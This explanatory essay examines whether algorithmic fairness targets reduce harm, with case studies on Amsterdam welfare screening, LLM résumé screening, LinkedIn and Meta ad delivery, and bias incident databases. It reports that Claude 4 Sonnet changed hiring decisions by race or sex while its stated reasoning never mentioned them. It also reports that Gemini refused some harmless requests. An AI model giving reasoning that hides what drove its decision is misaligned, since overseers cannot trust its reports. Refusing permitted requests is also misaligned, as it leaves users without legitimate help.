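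Chance is also hard to rule out. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher and a difference of about 18 people. If the model treated the sexes equally, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in six. If both rates were twice as high, a relative gap of at least 22% would appear about one time in thirty. Some of the reversal, and some of the success in testing, could therefore be noise.

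The clearest evidence concerns groups that nobody corrected for. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap. Both versions of the model were compared before the pilot, so a change in the applicants can't explain the difference. The city hadn't checked parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes.

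All these conclusions depend on totals the city calculated itself, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. When the city reran its analysis for the journalists, it couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the figures. In the pilot, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening according to Lighthouse Reports, but the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside it.

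Nobody knows how typical the Amsterdam case is. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that research on public-sector algorithms includes comparatively few independent evaluations of systems in use.

### Language models that screen job applicants

An employer that uses a language model to read résumés can set a fairness goal by telling the model to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex, along with one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple tests with little other context, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero.

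The researchers then kept the instructions against bias and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, three leading commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap in one open model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference.

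The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to reason before answering, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An employer who tested the models with a short instruction and spot-checked their explanations would have found nothing wrong.

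Removing names doesn't reliably prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore, and found that languages revealed ethnicity and hobbies revealed sex. In those tests, men with Chinese or Caucasian markers did better than women with Malay or Indian ones. Asking the models to give reasons didn't reliably reduce the bias, and may have increased it in some models.

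Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. They ran a model on examples that differed by race or sex and, for each group, averaged its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction that represents race or sex in the model. As the model processed real résumés, they shifted its activations to the midpoint along those directions, so that it could no longer easily distinguish the groups. Gaps between groups were then typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model can't apply it. The test scenarios typically lacked detailed job descriptions, so real screening could produce different gaps.

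A test can go out of date when the provider releases a new model, even if the context stays the same. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles each, using real job postings and without instructing the models to avoid bias. With GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, the callback rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for candidates with white-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women. An employer that had adjusted its process to offset the 2023 model's bias would have overcorrected after an update.

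The result also depends on what the employer asks the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. Part of this gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as describing men as decisive and women as empathetic. When both versions used the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A retailer could therefore meet its 3-point limit for interviews and still offer women less money.

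These experiments all used invented or adapted applications, and the newest models tested date from the first half of 2026. They show that a model can pass a fairness test in one setting and fail in another, but they don't measure how many real applicants have lost interviews as a result.

### When the goal causes the incident

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Within about three weeks of launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

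Image generators often depict doctors, for instance, as white men unless the user asks otherwise, and Google had tried to avoid this. In a blog post, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

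Showing a range of people makes sense when a request is for an unspecified doctor, who could be anyone, but not when it is for a German soldier in 1943. The aim of showing a range of people had no limits on where it applied. It also wasn't an explicit fairness goal in the strict sense, because nobody could check whether the range was wide enough. A more specific goal might have covered only requests that left race and sex open, and testing historical requests would probably have caught the problem before launch.

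### LinkedIn's representative search results

LinkedIn had more success with a narrower goal. In its Talent Search, a model ranks the candidates who match a recruiter's search. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company made the top results reflect the mix of men and women among everyone who matched.

If 40% of the matching candidates are women, the first five results must include at least two women and the first ten at least four. The system fills the list from the top. If either sex is about to fall below its minimum at a given position, the system adds that sex's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose sex hasn't reached its maximum.

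LinkedIn tested this in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters over three weeks. A random half saw the new ranking and the rest saw the old one.

| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

Skew is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the results to its target share, measured here for whichever sex was worse off. A skew of −0.259 means this sex had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all its recruiters.

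This goal was easier to maintain than Amsterdam's. LinkedIn enforced it as the last step before showing each list to the recruiter, and recalculated the target for every search, so the target changed with the candidates. LinkedIn also needed to know only each candidate's sex, whereas Amsterdam needed to know whose application really had a problem. But LinkedIn's goal applies only to candidates who match the recruiter's search. If a recruiter searches for ten years of unbroken experience, the search may exclude women who took career breaks, and the results can still be perfectly representative of the remaining candidates.

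The 2018 test was also LinkedIn's own, and covered only gender. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) collected search results for many occupations and inferred candidates' gender and race. It found that minority groups were under-represented near the top of the results in many searches. The audit came years later, added race and relied on inferences that are sometimes wrong, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

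LinkedIn had also begun to describe fairness differently. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) applies predictive parity, a form of calibration, to a feature that recommends other people's profiles. A ranking can meet predictive parity and still show few women near the top.

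## Does meeting a fairness target reduce the harm behind it?

LinkedIn chose and tested its own target. Meta agreed in court to a similar target for housing ads, and outsiders have tested the result. The people who see a housing ad on Facebook must roughly match, by sex and race, the audience the advertiser chose. A reviewer has repeatedly confirmed that Meta meets this target. The harm behind the target is that some people never hear about a home they could have rented or bought, but Meta can meet the target without more people hearing about homes.

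### The settlement

In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing marketers hide ads from African Americans. In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, the company restricted how housing advertisers could choose an audience. This didn't solve the problem, because an advertiser decides only who is eligible to see an ad. Facebook's algorithm then picks which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will click. Researchers found that the algorithm could favour one race or sex even when the advertiser had chosen a neutral audience.

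In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its ad algorithm relied partly on protected traits. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled at once. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, according to the department's online case summary. It also stopped using a tool that showed housing ads to people who resembled other users, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which went live in January 2023.

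### What the target measures

The system compares two figures for each group. Both count impressions, where one impression is one showing of an ad to one person.

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that people in the chosen audience saw in the past 30 days.
- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad.

The variance is half the sum of the differences:

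variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If the eligible ratios for men and women are both 0.5, and the delivery ratios are 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, the sum covers four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

This is statistical parity, weighted by how many ads people see. If an audience contains equal numbers of men and women, but the men saw 60% of the ads in the past month, the target for a housing ad is 60% men. The weighting is practical because Meta can't show many ads to someone who rarely opens Facebook, but it also builds any imbalance in earlier delivery into the target. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn, recommends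 goals that don't depend on past delivery.

The settlement requires only a set share of ads to keep their variance within a limit, and that share rose in stages during 2023. The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checks the results every four months. The figures below are for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Ads within the limit | Target to April 2023 | Result | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
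|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The 2023 results come from Guidehouse's first report and the later ones from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse recalculated Meta's figures and got exactly the same numbers. It also checked whether small samples or missing data could have inflated them, and found an effect of at most 0.8 points. But it worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and tested the underlying calculations only on invented users, so its findings are stronger evidence that Meta's arithmetic is correct than that the figures show who saw the ads.

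### How Meta changes who sees an ad

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't record race, so it estimates each user's race from their surname and postcode, and counts them as a member of a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

Each time a user could see an ad, Meta runs an auction between the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

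total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose an ad for a flat has a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.02 for one user and a quality score of 0.1. Its total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it loses to an ad for trainers worth 0.35. If too few people in this user's group have seen the ad for the flat, the system can multiply its bid by, say, 1.5. The total value rises to 0.4 and the ad wins. For users in a group that has already seen the ad too often, the system can lower the bid.

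The model that sets the adjustment receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid would narrow the gap.

Meta argues that the system brings an ad's actual audience closer to the intended one while protecting privacy. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president for civil rights, wrote that the industry had not agreed on how to make advertising fair but that Meta could not wait for consensus. He also announced that Meta would voluntarily extend the system to job and credit ads. The Justice Department concluded that the system would substantially reduce variances between intended and actual audiences, and stressed that a court was overseeing Meta's ad delivery for the first time.

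Another advantage of the target is that it applies to who actually sees an ad, which makes it harder to get around by changing the inputs. The 2019 settlement restricted what advertisers could ask for, but a later audit still found demographic bias in two of Meta's audience tools.

### Running the same ad twice

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first independent test of the system. The researchers ran each ad twice, once declared to Meta as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, each of which they expected to reach one group more than another.

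They built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list sex and race. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their media market, a region of the state. The researchers took Black voters from some markets and white voters from others, so they could infer a viewer's race from location. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions. With six ads, two traits and three audiences for each, they had 36 pairs.

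The system reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs in the race tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. There was less variance by sex to reduce, since 15 of 18 ads were already below 5% without the system.

These figures are somewhat circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads were bound to look close to their own average. But the estimate is probably about right, because the average was 42% Black and the researchers found that 43% of their voters whom Meta had matched to accounts were Black.

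But with the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.0%. This would happen if the system bid more for some users, because the budget would then run out sooner.

The researchers chose ads likely to skew, so a typical housing ad might need less correction and lose less of its audience than these averages. To keep the two versions of each ad from bidding against each other, the researchers also ran them on different audiences, so competition from other advertisers could have differed. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

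The voluntary extension did much worse. The researchers reran the hair-product ad but declared it as a job ad or a credit ad. The table shows the share of its impressions that went to Black users.

| Declared as | Share shown to Black users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Variance stayed above 10% for credit and employment ads, for which Meta hadn't published a target. The test used a single ad on three audiences, but it suggests that the same system reduced variance much less where no court had set a target.

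### Three objections to the target

Imana and colleagues also argue that the settlement's target is a poor measure of whether people hear about homes.

Their first objection is that the target counts impressions instead of people. If a housing ad's audience should be half women, Meta could show it once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance would be zero, even though only one woman had seen the ad. Nobody has shown that Meta does this, but meeting the target wouldn't rule it out. The researchers recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached.

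The second is that an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. Under the 81% target for race, Meta can let 19% of ads miss the limit, and nothing in the settlement prevents these from being the largest. In the researchers' sample of about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the 1.3 billion impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target while correcting only about a fifth of impressions. Again, this is a gap in the rules, not evidence of what Meta did. Guidehouse could check whether the ads that miss the limit are unusually large, and separate targets for small and large campaigns would close the gap.

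The third objection is that the target permits levelling down, because Meta can reduce variance by showing an ad less to the group that sees it most. This happened in the tests of the hair-product ad, which, without the system, went mostly to Black users and women. In four of the ad's six pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial number of viewers without a corresponding gain in the other.

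This hardly matters for a hair product, but with a flat, fewer Black people and fewer white people would hear about it, and the result would count as an improvement in the compliance report. Requiring the system not to reduce an ad's total audience would prevent this. Meta could also bear some of the cost, for instance by charging less when the system raises a bid.

The target also leaves some groups out. The government's complaint covered religion, disability, family status and national origin as well as race and sex, but the system adjusts only for race and sex. Ebadolahi adds that the system ignores combinations of traits. Suppose an ad has 100 impressions, 50 to Black men and 50 to white women. If the audience is half Black and half female, the variance is zero for both race and sex, even though no Black women saw the ad.

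### Splitting the budget

A fair audience could have cost less. Imana and colleagues tried the simpler method of splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared these with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system, again in 36 pairs. In most pairs, the split campaigns reached more people in every group measured, at a lower cost per person.

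This undermines any claim that fairness made the loss of reach unavoidable. Meta's system was below the fairness-accuracy frontier, so Meta could have improved results for advertisers and users without giving up balance.

The method has drawbacks, though. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Housing advertisers can't use the method themselves, since the settlement forbids Meta to offer them targeting by race or sex. Meta would have to apply it for them, sorting individual users by estimated race before deciding what to show them, whereas the current system uses race only to measure totals. Meta's version might also perform less well than the researchers', because surnames and postcodes are an unreliable guide to race, while the researchers had the voters' own records.

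Neither study tracked what people did after seeing an ad, so it remains unknown whether Meta's system helped any Black family find a home. Someone who sees an ad still has to click, apply, satisfy a landlord or lender and afford the home. The evidence shows that the system reduced a disparity in who saw ads and probably also reduced the number of people who saw them.

### After court oversight

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, ending Meta's duty to meet the target and report on it. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what happened to the system afterwards.

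Meta's technical pages offer only indirect clues. As of May 2026, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* (2026) still barred housing advertisers from choosing an audience by sex, postcode or narrow age range. That restriction affects who is eligible to see an ad, but not how the algorithm chooses among them. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log of updates to its advertising tools, lists no change to the housing rules up to November, but Meta could probably switch off the bid adjustments without any change that advertisers' software would detect.

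The log does record one change that affects outside tests. On 22 June, Meta replaced the media markets in its advertising reports with a different set of regions, so anyone repeating the 2025 evaluation would have to rebuild the audiences around the new regions. The change applied to all advertising and was therefore probably unrelated to the settlement. But without compliance reports, such tests may be the public's only way to learn whether the system still works.

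### Judges in Kentucky

In advertising, the algorithm itself determines who sees which ads, but in bail, hiring and welfare, a person usually makes the decision after seeing the algorithm's score, and can change the score's effect.

Narayanan quotes a 2018 study by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson of what happened when Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties responded by releasing more people, while judges in racially mixed urban counties changed their practice less. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. The gap did not arise because the scores were more racially biased than the judges.

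An invented example shows how this can widen a gap even if every judge treats the races alike:

| | Rural county | Urban county | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Rise in release rate, either race | 10 points | 2 points | |
| Extra white defendants released | 90 | 10 | 100 (7.1 points) |
| Extra Black defendants released | 10 | 10 | 20 (3.3 points) |

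The cause lies outside the scores, so testing them wouldn't find it and equalising the tool's error rates wouldn't remove it. The state would have to find out why urban judges were ignoring the scores, or change the rules for release.

People can also correct a tool by overriding it. Narayanan cites research showing that judges often override risk scores for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In another study he cites, 10% of judges made better predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information that it lacked. So the same score can be more or less fair depending on who uses it.

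### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan concludes from cases like these that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error. In his view, fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes a decision, including its officials, rules and appeals process. His argument that officials can't state their values in advance supports this view, as do three other arguments about harms that comparisons between groups leave out.

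First, the decision may be wrong for everyone. If COMPAS had made equal errors about Black and white defendants, courts would still have used it to jail people for crimes they might commit. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even short stays in jail do grave harm. They concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention, a problem that equal error rates wouldn't fix.

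The second is that a fair tool may not work. A hiring tool that picks 30% of applicants at random would meet the retailer's 3-point limit, given enough applicants, and have equal error rates for men and women. But the applicants it picked would be no more likely than the rest to make good managers. Narayanan suspects that some real products are not much better than random selection. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face raised the score considerably. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its tool predicts job performance.

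Third, people may have no way to challenge a mistake. In the Netherlands, an automated system wrongly flagged people for welfare fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. An appeal process could have helped them whatever their nationality. Narayanan thinks organisations have been quicker to correct statistical gaps than to offer appeals, because appeals need staff and they had often automated to save on staff.

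These are good reasons not to treat a fairness metric as proof of justice, but they don't make it a mistake to ask whether an algorithm is fair. Mechanics test a car's brakes even though safety also depends on the rest of the car, the driver and the road. The hospital tool that predicted cost had a fault in the algorithm itself, and comparing Black and white patients exposed it.

Defenders of algorithms also point out that human decision-makers are often worse. In a 2018 study of bail, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others simulated replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In the simulation, a court could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. When Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model, it went back to caseworkers who were also biased.

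Narayanan accepts the simulation but notes that it leaves open how many people a court should jail. A more practical problem is that a simulation assumes courts will follow the algorithm, while judges in Kentucky followed it more in some counties than in others. The simulated gains are therefore better read as what a court could achieve if its judges followed the algorithm, since buying the software doesn't ensure that they will.

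He does think the fairness movement has achieved something, and he credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with several real changes, including Meta's system and Amazon's decision to scrap a recruiting tool that was biased against women. He considers such cases rare, because in most others the disparity came from something that no change to the model could fix.

This probably explains the results of Meta's system. An algorithm caused the skew in who saw housing ads, so changing the algorithm could reduce it, and it did. But the settlement defined success as a ratio of impressions, which can improve even as fewer people hear about homes. A better target would fix that problem but wouldn't stop landlords from rejecting Black applicants who have seen the ad.

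Narayanan's more serious worry is that fairness work postpones deeper reform by making a bad process look respectable. He admits this is hard to test. The best evidence he offers is that hiring vendors have gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products work. This shows that an audit can distract from other problems, but not that employers would otherwise have reformed how they hire.

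## What do counts of reported bias incidents measure?

The three public collections of bias incidents depend mainly on the news, so they count the stories that journalists published and a database accepted. This limits what they can show about whether fairness goals prevent harm, although counting incidents is the obvious way to test this.

### Three collections of incidents

Anyone can submit a news article to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Editors decide which articles to accept and group those about the same event into one incident. They record allegations without ruling on whether each one is true, according to the editorial guide by Atherton and McGregor. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 articles in March 2025. Most contributors had submitted a single article, while a handful, mainly current or former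 editors, had submitted hundreds.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository works in a similar way but has a wider scope. The Toronto school boards' alphabetical sorting rule would fit there more easily than in a database of AI incidents.

The OECD explains that its monitor is automated. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

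| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Articles that people submit | Articles that people submit | Automatic scan of the news |
| Who decides | Editors | Editors | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Incidents and controversies | Actual harm, or harm that could plausibly happen |
| Size | Entry numbers up to 1828 (November 2026) | Hundreds of entries (2025) | About 19,660 entries (December 2026) |

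Suppose a newspaper reveals that the retailer's hiring tool favoured men in tests and that the retailer still plans to use it. The OECD's monitor could list this as a hazard and AIAAIC as a controversy. AIID excludes errors confined to testing, so it would normally leave this case out.

The OECD's total is more than ten times AIID's, partly because it includes so many hazards. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed an investor's warning that AI could cause human extinction and had two entries for the same fall in Bitcoin's price. It also classed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff had stopped the scam before the victim lost any money and the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm.

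Duplicates may be a particular problem for counts of bias incidents, because a discrimination lawsuit can stay in the news for years. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries.

### How many entries concern discrimination?

The share of incidents that count as bias depends heavily on the category used. *AI for All* classed almost half of the incidents it analysed as related to diversity and inclusion. Researchers at MIT use a language model to sort entries in the AI Incident Database into seven kinds of risk, and their *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists "Discrimination & Toxicity" as one of the three most common. This category includes offensive content as well as unequal treatment, so its total can't serve as a count of bias incidents.

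A recent batch of entries suggests a much smaller share. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026 into themes. Scams and impersonation made up 27 and political influence operations 25. The two themes most likely to contain bias cases were civil rights and public-sector decisions (eight entries) and employment, pricing and profiling (five entries). Together they make up 9% of the batch, and several of the 13 entries have little to do with bias. One is about petrol stations that allegedly used software to coordinate prices, and another is about the privacy of Indian students' data. The entry on Meta's AI-assisted layoffs does clearly allege unequal treatment, because the layoffs allegedly selected a disproportionate number of employees on protected leave.

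The "fairness" tag in the OECD's monitor doesn't solve the problem either. In early December it covered entries about a South Korean pupil who used AI to cheat in exams and about new Chinese rules on insider trading.

The total number of entries is growing quickly. The AI Incident Database (AIID) added 101 entries from August to October 2025, going by the numbering in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), and Atherton's next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 108 for the following three months. AIID added 148 from May to July, and its entry numbers rose by another 210 by mid-November, when the newest entry on its home page was number 1828. The total on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* rose from about 17,629 in mid-September to about 19,660 in early December, or about 25 a day. However, the OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news.

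Atherton warns against treating batches of database entries as measures of how often harm occurs. The mid-2026 batch contains many entries from Kosovo because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. If an editor spent a month on hiring lawsuits instead, the database would show a surge in entries about discrimination.

### Did discrimination entries fall in 2025?

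*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a January article in *Time*, used MIT's classification of entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and found that reports of discrimination and of AI-generated misinformation decreased in 2025. Reports of malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022, and reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots had also risen. The article gives no figures for the decrease in discrimination reports.

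Part of the fall may come from an incomplete year. Booth compares the total for the ten months to October 2025 with the total for all of 2024. If the discrimination figures covered the same ten months, a steady rate of entries would look like a 17% fall.

Late entries could also shrink the fall. In May 2026 or soon after, AIID added the case of Kimberlee Williams, whom Maryland police allegedly arrested by mistake in 2021 after a facial-recognition lead. Our World in Data cautions in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the database keeps revising its counts for past years. Discrimination cases probably enter the database later than most because a lawsuit can take years to bring out the evidence, whereas a deepfake can be in the news within hours.

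Press attention has clearly shifted toward deepfakes. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in AIID. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined, according to Booth. TechRound reports that deepfakes made up 179 of the database's 346 incidents in 2025. Journalists and editors have limited time, so deepfakes could crowd out other stories. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also finds that some themes are losing coverage relative to others. But a theme's share of coverage can shrink while its number of stories stays the same. If the database had 40 discrimination entries in each of two years while its total rose from 150 to 300, their share would halve, from 27% to 13%. Crowding out can explain a fall in the number of entries only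 if journalists wrote fewer stories about discrimination or editors added fewer of them.

Classification is another possible cause. MIT's model assigns each incident to one kind of risk, so if someone uses AI to harass women with fake sexual images, the entry might go under malicious use and not be counted as discrimination. As such cases become more common, more unequal harm could be recorded under other headings. The classifier has also had little testing. In MIT's pilot study, two experts agreed on labels for ten incidents, and several language models matched those labels about as well as the experts had initially matched each other. With only ten incidents, changing one label moves the score by ten percentage points. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model, which could change the trend. On its tracker's website, MIT describes the patterns as indicative and in need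 of further analysis.

The OECD's figures have a sharper break because its monitor switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024. The OECD has been reclassifying earlier entries to match, but until it finishes, any comparison of 2024 with 2025 will partly reflect the change in method.

Discrimination may also have fallen. As described earlier, newer language models no longer favour white-sounding names in at least one large hiring test. But far more organisations now use AI, so the share of systems that discriminate would have had to fall faster than the number of systems grew. Federal disparate-impact enforcement in the United States has also weakened since April 2025, which could reduce the number of cases uncovered. Some evidence supports the shift in attention, late entries and the single-category rule as explanations, and these could plausibly lower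 the counts on their own, so the counts can't show whether harm fell as well.

### From harm to database entry

Suppose the retailer's hiring tool marks down a capable woman for a career break, and she doesn't get an interview. Several things have to happen before her case can appear in a database of bias incidents.

A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool has to notice the bias before she can report it. She won't learn from a standard rejection email that a similar man got an interview, and she may not know that software was involved. One recent entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) concerns an allegation that hiring tools from the company Eightfold secretly scored job applicants.

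Even if she suspects discrimination, the retailer and its provider hold the records that would show a pattern.

Someone therefore has to investigate, and the provider is best placed to do it but has reasons not to. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) points out that a written account of harm can become evidence against the company in court. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database (AIID), hoped that companies and governments would share their own incident records, but after eight years this has mostly not happened. Many companies instead keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". They also leave nearly all publicly known incidents out of their securities filings.

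Governments could collect the records, as they do for plane crashes and drug side effects. McGregor thinks this is politically difficult because it would expose powerful companies to lawsuits, and advises governments to begin with security incidents, where there is more agreement. That may be realistic, but it would delay the collection of records on bias.

Finally, a journalist has to consider the story worth covering, and someone has to submit it to the database. Atherton told *Time* that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents and that not all of those stories reach the database.

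A deepfake scam passes these filters much more easily. The victim knows the money is gone, a single case is enough to prove harm, and the fake video makes a good story. This difference alone would make scams look more common relative to discrimination than they are.

### Why less harm can mean more reports

A simple model shows how the filters affect a comparison between companies:

reports = systems × share that harm × share detected × share reported

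Suppose two firms each run 100 systems (the numbers in this example are invented). One has a fairness goal and checks its results, so fewer of its systems do harm and people find out about a larger share of those that do. The other has no fairness goal and rarely checks.

| | Firm with a goal | Firm without a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 100 | 100 |
| Share that harm | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful systems | 10 | 20 |
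| Share detected | 60% | 20% |
| Harmful systems detected | 6 | 4 |
| Share of those reported | 50% | 50% |
| Public reports | 3 | 2 |

The firm with half as many harmful systems has 50% more public reports. It would have fewer reports than its competitor only if it detected less than 40% of its harmful systems, and 40% is twice the competitor's detection rate.

The same thing can happen within one firm over time. If the firm without a goal starts monitoring and raises its detection rate to 60% before it fixes anything, its reports rise from 2 to 6. When it then halves the number of harmful systems, its reports fall to 3. A critic who compared only the first and last counts would conclude that monitoring had made the firm worse.

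Counts this small also vary by chance. If reports arrive at random at average rates of 3 and 2 a year, the firm with the goal would have more reports in about 58% of years, fewer in about 25%, and the same number in the rest. One year's record is therefore weak evidence of which firm is which, even for someone who knows all the rates.

In the model, half of the detected cases become public at both firms. But a firm that finds its own problems may fix them quietly, and if it made only a tenth of them public, its reports would fall to 0.6. So a fairness goal can raise or lower the number of reports. Estimating harm from reports requires the detection and reporting rates, which the databases don't contain. They often don't identify the company responsible either. Booth notes that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer.

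### Facial recognition in British policing

British police forces have used facial recognition for years, and the public record of its errors began mostly with individual cases. The AI Incident Database lists the case of Shaun Thompson, whom officers reportedly stopped near London Bridge in February 2024 after cameras on a police van wrongly matched him to a suspect. A mistaken stop is obvious to the person stopped, but one case can't show whether the software makes more mistakes about Black people than about other people.

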